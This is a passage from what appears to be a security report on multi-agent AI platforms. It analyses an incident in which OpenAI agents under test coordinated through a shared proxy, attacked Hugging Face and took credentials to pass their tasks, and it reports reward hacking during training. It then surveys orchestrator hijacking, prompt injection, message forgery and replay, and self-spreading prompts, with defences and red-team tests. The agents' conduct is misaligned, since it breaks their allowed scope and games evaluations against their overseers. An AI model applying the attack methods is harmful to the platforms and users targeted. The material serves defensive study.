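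The terms of the review are also open to criticism. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the review period, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any information that was not already public. The reviewers say their text mentions every important removal they know of. They also admit that some of their editing decisions took account of the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in. The larger problem is probably that the agreed questions did not cover the training in May, the attack on OpenAI's cluster, OpenAI's response or its planned repairs, so the reviewers did not examine them. The only evidence for most of these is OpenAI's own account.

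### Behaviour, containment or response?

There are at least three explanations of the incident, and they lead to different repairs.

| Explanation | What went wrong | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | Agents pursued a passing score by means they knew to be outside their task | METR and Redwood studied the behaviour in July, but not its origin in training |
| Containment failure | Separate sandboxes shared a proxy that could store messages and reach the internet | JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws, and Hugging Face has its own logs of the break-in |
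| Incident-response failure | Staff saw warning signs in May and June and the tests went on | Nothing |

The tasks that agents discussed on the board support the first explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed there. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task the models had solved. Some unsolved tasks may just be very hard, but the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents that could not make honest progress kept looking for other ways to pass, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to end up on the board.

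Training had probably encouraged this behavior. OpenAI found a case in which an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program instead broke into the place where the original was stored and earned a reward for copying it. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also became more common over one of the research model's training runs.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Hugging Face believed they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many already had the right answer and expected the scoring to reject it. OpenAI says its version of the scoring had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved the agents' scores.

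Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the board. A few refused to take part. OpenAI also reports that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, although the experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself. Even a reduction that large may not be enough at this scale. If 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, and a single agent found the 14 credentials and posted them for the others. This comparison is rough, because seven agents would have had far less help from each other.

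SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* favours the second explanation. It argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were not, and that the remedies are familiar, such as isolating whatever executes code and giving it few, short-lived credentials. OpenAI's account moved in this direction. In its first statement in July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and emphasised one unknown flaw in the proxy. By August it had described several flaws, as well as a message board that at first had worked without exploiting any flaw. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities in Artifactory.

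OpenAI also concedes much of the third explanation. It says it should have acted sooner on some early signs. It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring in its review, when it already knew what had happened.

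Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under American computer-crime law. He compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from its laboratory.

The second explanation is the most useful to platform designers because it does not depend on why an agent misbehaves. A human intruder with control of one sandbox could have used the same proxy in the same way. But containment alone does not explain why so many of the hundreds of agents tried to work together once the shared proxy let them, and the impossible tasks help to explain that. Stopping the tests on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, would also have taken much less work than any redesign.

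### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely and cut off outbound access from its research sandboxes. It then removed Artifactory from that environment. It also required each workload to run in its own small virtual machine, which isolates it from the host more strongly than an ordinary container does. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped using the research model that drove the attack and all models derived from it.

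The longer-term plan in OpenAI's technical report addresses the weakness that the July rebuild missed. It bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a cached service for particular jobs. Two separate sets of controls enforce this, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster, and neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach, and plans to have its own models test these boundaries continuously.

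This is a better repair than the one of 5 and 6 July because it is designed to allow for some component failing. But agents still need software packages and sometimes web pages, so some shared service will have to supply them. The cached service could be misused as Artifactory was if agents can leave text in it for one another or make it send requests of their choosing. OpenAI's report doesn't give enough detail to tell whether they can, and the outside reviewers did not examine the plan.

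OpenAI also changed its alerts. Its monitors now cover all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had followed that timetable on 19 July, the tests would have stopped at about 13:00, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule would also have changed the 27 June decision if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe, because the responders knew at the time that the activity was real.

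OpenAI also paused reward-based training of the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when the technical report came out on 26 August, while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

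## Can an attacker steer the orchestrator?

An outsider can sometimes get past a platform's limits through its orchestrator, using only a web page that one of the agents will read. This attack, called control-flow hijacking, changes which agent acts next or what task it gets by corrupting the reports the orchestrator relies on.

### How a web page becomes an assignment

Suppose the furniture maker's buyer asks for current timber prices, and the orchestrator sends the web agent to a supplier's site. An attacker has altered the page to look like an error message, which says the prices will appear only after a further step, such as running a file. The web agent can't run files and does nothing harmful itself. It reports that the page did not open and passes on the suggested step.

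The orchestrator has a status report from one of its own agents but has not read the page itself. Because handling errors is part of its job, it assigns the remedy to the agent that can run code. That agent receives what looks like a normal assignment and carries it out.

The stranger's text gained trust each time an agent passed it on, although nothing checked it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "boundary laundering". In control-flow hijacking, the agent that reads the page only has to pass on a false report, whereas ordinary prompt injection has to get that agent to do the damage itself.

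Triedman and colleagues define the attack formally. A multi-agent system is a directed graph (A, C), where A is a set of agents A₁, …, Aₙ and C is the set of connections between them. A run of the system is an action trace, a list of actions in which the output of each one helps to determine the next. For the buyer's question, part of the trace might be:

orchestrator → web agent reads d → orchestrator → code agent compares prices

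Here d is the supplier's page. The attacker replaces d with a page d′, chosen so that the trace becomes:

orchestrator → web agent reads d′ → actions chosen by the attacker

The first part of the trace is unchanged, and the attacker controls the rest. The attacker also doesn't need to add a connection to the graph, because the harmful assignment can travel along one the platform routinely uses.

An attacker could target any of the five decisions that Zhang lists. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked three of them in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. They got the orchestrator to send work to the wrong agent in 32% of attempts, to combine results wrongly in 28%, and to keep a compromised job running in 24%. These figures are on the high side because the paper tested three models from 2024 and reports only the most vulnerable one for each attack.

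### The 2025 experiments

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks with near-default settings. In AutoGen, they tested three orchestrators. Magentic-One keeps a written ledger of the task, Selector picks the next agent without a ledger, and the third rotates through the agents in a fixed order. They also tested CrewAI's default orchestrator and MetaGPT's Data Interpreter. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the Gemini models did not work in CrewAI.

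In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page. The page led the system to download a file that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers used three kinds of false error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. They altered the agent that runs code so that it recorded a success instead of running the attack.

For comparison, they tried three known prompt-injection templates, and also asked the systems outright to run malicious code.

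| Orchestrator | Hijacking, average over models | Hijacking, highest for one model | Prompt injection | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | 98% | – | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed rotation | 58% | 100% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI, default | 53% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 45% | 90% | 0% | 50% |

The averages of 45% to 64% are approximate. Simple means of the paper's results for each model are somewhat higher, between 49% and 77%.

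GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web tests. The transcripts help explain the difference. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version, with a comment saying not to execute it, and the code runner executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code, which is data, but reported success to the orchestrator in the metadata. The orchestrator acted on the metadata and told the coding agent to run the code.

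In one breach, the user asked only for a description of a harmless file. The system provided it, then explored the rest of the folder, found an attack file and ran it.

Success also depended on how the attack arrived. On AutoGen, a single page containing both the false error and the code worked only 19% to 22% of the time, while a screenshot of the text worked 27% to 36%. Stealing a user's data through a web page took more steps. On CrewAI, its success rate ranged from 3% when the system used GPT-4o-mini throughout to 27% when it used GPT-4o throughout. The researchers think stronger orchestrators carry out multi-step attacks more reliably, as they do any other long task.

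### Have the rates held on newer models?

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on current models. In the closest test, Peters-Gill and colleagues took a single-agent benchmark of email, banking, messaging and travel tasks and divided its tools among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each model. With no added defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5.

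That is a large improvement, although the attacks came from a fixed set and nobody adapted them to the newer models. Zero successes in 949 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, if each of the 200 agents on the example platform read one hostile page and their chances were independent, the attacker would have a 55% chance of at least one success.

Success rates against single agents also vary greatly with the attack, from zero to 84% for GPT-5.4. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that hand-written versions of published attacks failed in all 140 valid multi-step browser tests on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded about 58% to 59% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 10% to 13% on Claude Opus 4.6.

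*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) gives a possible reason for this spread. Skills are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular job. GPT-5.4 carried out the harmful goal in 3.5% of attempts when one skill stated it openly, 17.4% when one skill merged the attack with the task, and 84.3% when the attack was spread over a chain of skills. The test did not involve an orchestrator, but orchestrators routinely split work into small steps, and Arora and colleagues had found that agents given only a small step could not see its harmful purpose.

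An attack may also work better when it comes from another agent. In the travel-planning conversations of *ConVerse* (2025), attacks by the other agent succeeded 55% of the time against GPT-5, 33% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4% against Claude Sonnet 4. Yet GPT-5 was among the models that rarely carried out harmful actions in the large public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The two tests counted success differently, so trust between agents may not explain the whole gap.

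Persistence also helps the attacker. Contestants in that competition beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but that is still about 60 successes. In *AgentDyn* (2026), attacks adapted by hand succeeded 2% to 6% of the time against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

So the 2025 rates of 45% to 64% are probably far too high for the same attacks on the best current models. But the low rates don't show that the problem has gone away, since they come mostly from old attacks, while the high rates come mostly from attacks that nobody had trained the models to resist.

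### Whom the orchestrator believes

An orchestrator often has to choose between reports that disagree. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) studied how a subagent's displayed identity affects this choice. In each of the 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator had four subagents, one of which had a risky goal. The orchestrator saw a label for each subagent, which might give its model, its tier (expensive or cheap) or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. Some labels were false. The researchers tested eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and collected 27,826 valid runs.

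The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Reversing the labels may not explain the whole difference, because the group of models behind them also changed in the paper's worked examples.

In the study's best-known result, orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another subagent had contradicted it. The figure was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.0% for Kimi K3 in the same software. But Mao and colleagues count only 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, so the 72% seems to describe a small part of the benchmark. More often, there was no contradiction. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, nothing contradicted any response in 48.8% of tasks.

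The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it corrected itself afterwards.

The researchers then tried three defences on one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in three harnesses (the software that connects an orchestrator to its subagents). They hid the labels, proved that the labels were genuine, or required a check before any change to the workspace. The table shows scores for the harm left at the end of a run, where higher is worse.

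| Defence | Harm, OpenCode | Harm, OpenClaw | Harm, Pi | Seconds per task, OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 153 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 270 |
| Prove the labels | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 266 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 341 |

Mao and colleagues recommend hiding the labels, which improved 20 of their 24 measurements, but none of the three defences consistently reduced final harm. Proving that the labels were genuine made things worse in every harness, presumably because an orchestrator gives more weight to a proven label, even though the proof does not make the agent's advice safe. A platform that adds signed identities for its agents should therefore test whether its orchestrator gives them too much weight. It can do this by giving the risky role to an agent with a genuine, prestigious label and checking whether the orchestrator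 still drops that agent's advice when another agent contradicts it.

### A second model as a check

Triedman and colleagues left testing defences to later work. Their group has since published *Breaking and fixing defenses against control flow hijacking in multi-agent systems* (2026, as cited by Mao and colleagues). Other groups have tested several kinds of defence. The easiest to add is a second model that checks whether each step fits the user's task.

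The 2025 experiments give some reason to doubt that this is enough. Magentic-One's ledger is supposed to keep a run on task, but hijacking worked 58% of the time in Magentic-One and 64% of the time in Selector, a similar system without the ledger. A well-made hijack is hard to catch this way because it fits the task. The buyer wants prices, and according to the report, running the file is how to get them. Safin and colleagues cite a similar argument by Ando, that an auditor may approve an unsafe action because it matches the user's request.

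Safin and colleagues ran their experiment on a pipeline built with the LangGraph framework. A Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task in a fixed order to a Researcher, a Validator (the checking model) and an Executor. The Researcher and the Validator both run Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe. In one attack, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed somebody had already verified and approved the task.

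The paper separately measures two ways an attack can succeed. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of unsafe tasks that reach execution. The Judgment Bypass Rate is the share of unsafe tasks under attack in which the attacker bypasses the Validator's genuine review. In the runs with forged approvals, the Judgment Bypass Rate was 100% by construction, but the Unsafe Action Rate was 0% because checks outside the model blocked the unsafe tasks. A test that measured only final harm would have missed the complete failure of the Validator's review.

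The false document never fooled the Validator, so its Judgment Bypass Rate was 0%. But the fake approval made the Validator overcautious, and it also rejected 49% of the safe tasks, though this estimate is uncertain (95% interval 28% to 70%). An attacker who cannot take control of such a pipeline might still stop about half of its work by planting an obvious forgery.

The researchers then added an Observer, another call to the same model, to remove claims of prior approval before the Validator read the document. False rejections fell to 7%. The Validator also became less cautious and approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the checks outside the model stopped those tasks. These results come from one model and a very conspicuous forgery. A subtler forgery would probably get past both the Observer and the Validator more often.

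A red team should try to get a checking model to approve a harmful step using a report that makes the step look necessary. It should also try to get the model to block legitimate work by planting a document that looks suspicious.

### Permitted calls and fixed plans

A platform can also decide in advance which agents may call which others. Paul and Nandy drew a graph of the permitted messages in their six-agent system and added a monitor that flagged messages outside the graph, unusual message volumes and unusual content. Attacks on the orchestrator then succeeded in 4.5% of attempts, down from 28%. The monitor adds no delay because it doesn't hold messages while it checks them, but its alarm could come too late. Testers should measure whether the alarm comes before the harmful call runs.

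A graph of this kind limits which agents may call which others, but not what they ask for. AutoGen's fixed rotation is about as strict as such a graph can be, and hijacking still worked 58% of the time, because the agent that runs code gets its turn anyway. On the example platform, the buyer's question needs a web agent, an orchestrator and a code agent, in that order. The hijack follows the same path, so blocking that path would also stop the buyer's work. The claim for a red team to test is that no permitted path leads from an agent that reads outside content to one that can do damage, and this is probably false for most useful platforms.

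CaMeL, a defence designed for single agents, goes further by fixing the plan in advance. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the tool calls to make. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Untrusted text can therefore change a value in the program, such as a price, but can't add a call.

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that protecting every agent in this way does not protect the system. They built three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2 and asked the orchestrator to summarise job applications and send the summary to a colleague. An attacker's instruction in the database did not change the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned an extra email to the attacker.

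They also prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of at least two agents with a tool that returns untrusted text, assuming the agents can do ordinary things like passing a tool's result to one another. In any such hierarchy, some request will make one agent read untrusted text and put it into another agent's instructions. The second agent's plan then depends on that text, and so does the plan of the whole system. The proof shows only that such a request exists. In the benchmark, attacks on individually protected agents succeeded 0.2% of the time on average, but every success was of this type.

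Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, splits each assignment into an instruction and a separate set of values. Ordinary software ensures that the instruction doesn't depend on anything a tool returned. The values carry everything else, and the receiving agent's planner can't see them. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against multi-CaMeL on any of the five models.

This protection makes the agents less flexible. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the total drop was about 14 points. Most failures happened because the plan was fixed before the agents saw any data, so they could not add steps they later found they needed. In some cases, a sub-agent that could not find data for the requested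 dates returned data for nearby dates, and the parent agent continued with that data.

Testers should look first at the gaps in the guarantee. It covers parent agents that call child agents, but not message queues, shared memory or agents that communicate as equals, so it would not cover the example platform's message bus. False data can also still affect which of the planned steps run. If the plan is to send a complaint to any supplier whose prices have risen too far, a false price increase will trigger one. The software that enforces the separation can also miss indirect dependencies, for example when untrusted text determines whether a value gets set. A good test is to keep the user's request the same, change only the untrusted content, and look for any call that was not in the original plan.

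### Authorization outside the model

A third approach limits what the agents can do when an attacker does steer the orchestrator. Paul and Nandy gave each agent only the tools for its role and enforced this at the tool gateway, where no prompt could change it. Attacks on the orchestrator still succeeded 16% of the time, but no agent used a tool outside its role, and the restriction added no delay.

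The policy check in the experiment by Safin and colleagues works in a similar way. It receives the proposed action and the resources involved, but not the documents the agents have read, so a persuasive document can't influence it. The check determines whether the platform should allow a request, while the signed tokens show only where the request came from.

The main weakness of these checks is that an attacker can do harm using only permitted actions. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) tested a system with a database agent, an email agent and ordinary access control. The attacker had no right to see the private records but could put text in a public table. The attack took effect only when a user with full access asked a question that led the database agent to that text. The agent then used that user's rights to fetch the private records and got the orchestrator to have the email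 agent send them out.

The access control worked as intended throughout, because that user was allowed to read the records and that agent was allowed to send email. Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, and at least one version of the attack worked on every model except Claude Sonnet 4. To stop the attack, a policy has to track data from one action to the next. CaMeL can enforce such policies, for example by refusing to send private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any such policies, so their results don't show how much legitimate work the policies would block.

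The other drawback is that somebody has to write the policy. The hand-written policy in the LangGraph study matched the correct answer on all 60 tasks, but the same researchers had written the tasks. A platform with ten tenants will have many more borderline cases, and whoever writes its policy will face pressure to settle them by allowing more.

Authorization outside the model seems the best of these defences to rely on, because it is the only one designed to hold after the orchestrator has been fooled. To test it, the testers take full control of the orchestrator in a test copy of the platform and look for any sequence of permitted actions that ends in a forbidden result, such as the furniture maker's contracts reaching another tenant. They should also check the source of the data the policy uses. If the policy identifies a request's tenant or user from text that an agent wrote, an attacker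 who steers that agent can also steer the policy's decisions.

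## What can go wrong with messages between agents?

A policy check relies on the message bus to report correctly who sent a request and for which tenant. An attacker who can forge, change, repeat or redirect messages may therefore get past a well-written policy without changing the policy itself. Even when every message is genuine, an agent can still treat text from another agent as an instruction.

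### What encryption and signatures prove

An encrypted channel, usually TLS (the protocol behind secure web addresses), stops outsiders from reading or changing traffic between two machines and lets each machine check the other's identity. On the example platform, however, each agent has a channel only to the bus. The bus decrypts every message and re-encrypts it for the receiver, so an intruder in the bus can read and change them all.

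A digital signature protects a message all the way from sender to receiver. The sender's software computes a code from the message and a private key, and the receiver checks it with the matching public key. If anyone changes even one character, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. If twenty agents share that key, the signature doesn't show which of them signed.

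Neither method shows that the message is true. A web agent fooled by a fake error page can still send the orchestrator a report with a valid signature.

### Forged and altered messages

The simplest way to forge a message is to give a false sender name. This works without breaking any encryption if the bus accepts whatever name an agent writes. A compromised web agent, for example, can name "orchestrator" as the sender and give the code agent a task. The bus should instead fill in the sender itself, from the credentials the agent logged in with. To test this, a red team takes control of one agent and tries to send messages under every other agent's name.

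*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker can do by altering messages alone. The attacker controlled no agents, and knew the task given to the team of agents but not how the team was organised. It intercepted the messages sent to one agent. A language model used these messages to write instructions suited to that agent's role, and revised the instructions after each exchange. The teams had three to six agents, ran GPT-4o, and either answered multiple-choice questions or wrote programs.

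The attacker wanted the team to change its answer in a specified way, add an unwanted function to its code, or refuse to help. The table shows how often the attack worked in the AutoGen framework. In a mesh, every agent can message every other agent.

| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Mesh | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer to a biology question | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
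| Add a function to a program | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refuse a biology question | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |

He and colleagues suggest that the other agents noticed a wrong answer more easily than an extra function, which did not interfere with the program's main job. Timing also mattered. In the mesh, the success rate for changed answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the attacker targeted the last agent to speak instead of the second.

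These rates come from an old model and may be much lower today. A signature on each message would also have exposed this attacker, who changed the text in transit, but not one who controls the sending agent and can sign the same text.

### How A2A and MCP handle identity

The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), says the protocol's first stable version, 1.0, was released in March 2026. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* keeps identity out of the messages. The calling agent sends its credentials with each web request, and the server must authenticate every request and check, under its own rules, what the caller may do.

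Because the credentials belong to the connection, the last agent in a chain normally sees the identity of the agent that called it, not the identity of the buyer who asked the question. If a policy depends on the buyer's identity, the platform has to pass it along separately.

An A2A agent advertises itself with an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, web address and accepted forms of login. The specification allows providers to sign their cards and recommends that clients check the signatures, but it requires neither. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes attackers who copy a trusted card and change only the address. A card's descriptions also go into the client model's context, so a prompt injection hidden in them can reach the model. A valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has changed it since, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that it doesn't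 show the agent is safe. Testers can put a look-alike card in a test registry and count how many agents connect to it.

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from 28 July 2026 (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). Authorization is still optional in this revision, according to a guide by the vendor WorkOS (2026). Tool servers that run as local processes beside the agent take their credentials from the environment, where the agent's own code may be able to read them.

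The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires servers that use authorization to check that each token was issued for them. Without this check, a malicious tool could use the token an agent gave it to open the furniture maker's file store. WorkOS says the check is "still widely omitted", so a red team should send each server a valid token meant for a different one.

### Repeated messages

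Suppose the orchestrator signs an instruction to order 40 oak boards, and an attacker with access to the message bus delivers it three times. Every copy passes the signature check. To reject the repeats, the receiver has to remember the identifier of each instruction it has already accepted. The signature must cover that identifier along with the recipient, the task and an expiry time. Otherwise, the attacker could change the identifier or deliver the order to a different agent.

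Repeats also happen without an attacker. Ghumare notes that A2A agents must try to deliver each progress notice at least once, and that the specification allows duplicates. In the July revision of the Model Context Protocol, a client whose connection breaks must resend its request under a new identifier. The server can't recognise the repeat by comparing request identifiers, so the platform needs an identifier for the action itself, such as an order number. Testers can cut the connection just after an order goes through, let the platform recover, and count the orders.

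Attackers can reuse approvals too. In A2A, an agent can pause a task until a person or another agent supplies a credential or an approval. Ghumare stresses that a credential obtained during one pause must not be assumed to cover later messages in the same task. A tester can get approval for a small purchase, then check whether a larger one goes through without a new approval request.

### Messages to the wrong tenant

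A message can be genuine, unaltered and encrypted, and still go to the wrong tenant. When several tenants share one A2A address, each message can include a tenant field, but the protocol does not define what the value means. If one of the furniture maker's agents logs in correctly and then writes a competitor's name in the field, a server that checks only the field will connect it to the competitor's agents. The server should determine the tenant from the login and refuse the request if the field does not match.

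Identifiers can cause the same problem. MCP's July revision removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the agent a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument. Handles can appear in text that models read and write, and an agent might copy one into a report. If the server accepts a handle from anyone who has it, anyone who reads the report can access the work that the handle identifies.

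Ghumare's equivalent rule for A2A is that knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to read the task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the server also has to check access before any query that could reveal whether the task exists. A tester who requests a competitor's task and then a nonexistent one should get the same response both times.

Shared caches can also send data to the wrong tenant. MCP servers must now mark results such as file contents "public" or "private", which controls whether a shared cache may keep them. If a server wrongly marks a contract public, the cache could supply it to another tenant even though both tenants logged in correctly. Testers can put a unique string in each tenant's files and search for it in the answers that other tenants receive.

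### Floods

A faulty or hostile instruction could make each of the furniture maker's twenty agents forward every message to the other nineteen. One message would become 19, then 361, then 6,859, and the platform would pay for every copy that a model reads. The A2A specification recommends rate limits on all operations but does not require them.

When tenants share a message bus, each tenant needs a rate limit, as well as each agent. If the bus can carry 1,000 messages a minute and each agent may send 20, a tenant with fifty agents can fill it. With ten tenants, limiting each to 100 messages a minute would stop any one of them from blocking the rest. To test this, the red team floods the bus from one tenant and measures the delay for the others. It should also check that the operator's commands to stop agents still get through, since the operator will need them most during a flood.

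An attacker who can alter messages may be able to stop work without flooding the system. In experiments by He and colleagues, attempts to make a team of agents refuse its task succeeded between 64% and 99% of the time across all datasets, layouts and frameworks.

### Hostile text that spreads

In the hijacking attacks in the previous section, a false report changed what the orchestrator did next. Hostile text can also tell agents to copy it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes text that makes an agent abandon its own task, do something for the attacker, and repeat the text in its output. The next agent reads that output and does the same. The text can assign different tasks to different agents, and the agents can add stolen data to a shared note as they pass it along.

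*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports results for a similar attack, Morris-II, on email assistants. The experiment used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. An assistant stored a hostile email, retrieved it later while writing a new message, and copied the email's instructions and some private details into that message. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised another assistant.

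In a test of twenty successive steps, the attack kept working nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the chance of failure was the same at every step, Gemini passed the attack on about 98% of the time at each step. Both models date from 2024. The experiment shows that such a worm is feasible, but not that one has spread through public email.

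A hostile agent can also work gradually. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The target was a financial assistant that used A2A to send questions to a research assistant controlled by the attacker. When a user asked for market news, the research assistant first asked the financial assistant a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant's answers revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's whole conversation. In a second demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. An ordinary user would have seen only the final news summary.

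Unit 42 gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. It had not seen the attack in real use, and it does not claim to have found a flaw in A2A. Every message came from the agent the victim had chosen to contact, so signatures would not have stopped the attack.

Unit 42 considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents. On the example platform, the main danger would be an outside agent, such as a timber supplier's quotation agent. Unit 42 also thought MCP less exposed because its tool servers mostly handle isolated calls, but that now seems too reassuring. Under the July revision, a tool server can respond to a request by asking for more information, and the client then repeats the request with the answers. A malicious server could use this to ask leading questions too.

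### Chains, stars and meshes

The number of agents that hostile text can reach depends on how they are connected. Suppose the text compromises each agent that receives it with probability s, independently, and each compromised agent sends it once along each of its connections. If the furniture maker's twenty agents form a chain, an attack that starts at one end compromises s + s² + … + s¹⁹ others on average. If they form a star, where all messages go through a central agent, an attack that starts at an outer agent compromises s + 18s² others on average.

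| Arrangement | Further agents compromised, s = 50% | Further agents compromised, s = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, starting with the first agent | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Star, starting with an outer agent | 5.0 | 0.01 |
| Star, starting with the central agent | 9.5 | 0.19 |
| Mesh | 19.0 | 0.23 |

In a mesh, each compromised agent can reach 19 others, so the attack tends to grow when s is above 1/19, or about 5%. If all 200 agents on the platform formed one mesh, the threshold would fall to about 0.5%, barely above the 0.4% rate that tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues could not rule out for GPT-5.5. If the agents all run the same model, a complete takeover is more likely than these averages suggest.

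He and colleagues found the chain the most vulnerable arrangement overall. This seems to contradict the table because they measured whether the attack corrupted the team's final output, not how many agents it reached. A three-agent chain has only one path to the final answer, and an attacker in the middle controls everything that follows. In a mesh, the attacker's text reaches more agents, but some of them can object before the team answers. A designer who cares most about correct answers might therefore choose a mesh, while one who is more worried about a worm would do better with a chain or a star, where the central agent needs the most protection.

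### Channels nobody designed

A platform designed as a star, with all messages passing through a central bus, can still operate as a mesh. Agents can pass messages through any store that one can write to and another can read, as happened with OpenAI's package proxy. These messages bypass the bus, so its signatures, permissions and rate limits don't apply to them.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how hostile instructions can copy themselves through saved memory, which a platform stores at the end of one session and loads at the start of the next. The agent that sends the instructions may have stopped running long before the agent that receives them starts. The paper describes a similar risk in AutoGen's group chats, where all agents process a shared message history.

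A defender can look for such stores by listing every place where an agent can leave data, and which agents can write to and read from each one. The list should include memories, shared files, logs, caches, error messages, job titles and file names. A store is an undeclared channel if it connects two agents that are not supposed to communicate, or if it lets agents communicate outside the bus.

The list will probably be incomplete, so the team then checks it by experiment. The team first groups agents that have the same permissions. If each of the ten tenants has three kinds of agent, the platform has 30 groups and 900 pairs of a writing group and a reading group, including each group paired with itself. One test agent from each group writes a random marker, unique to that group, everywhere it can. A second agent from each group then searches everything it can read for all 30 markers. Because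 each marker identifies the group that wrote it, 30 rounds of writing and 30 searches cover all 900 pairs.

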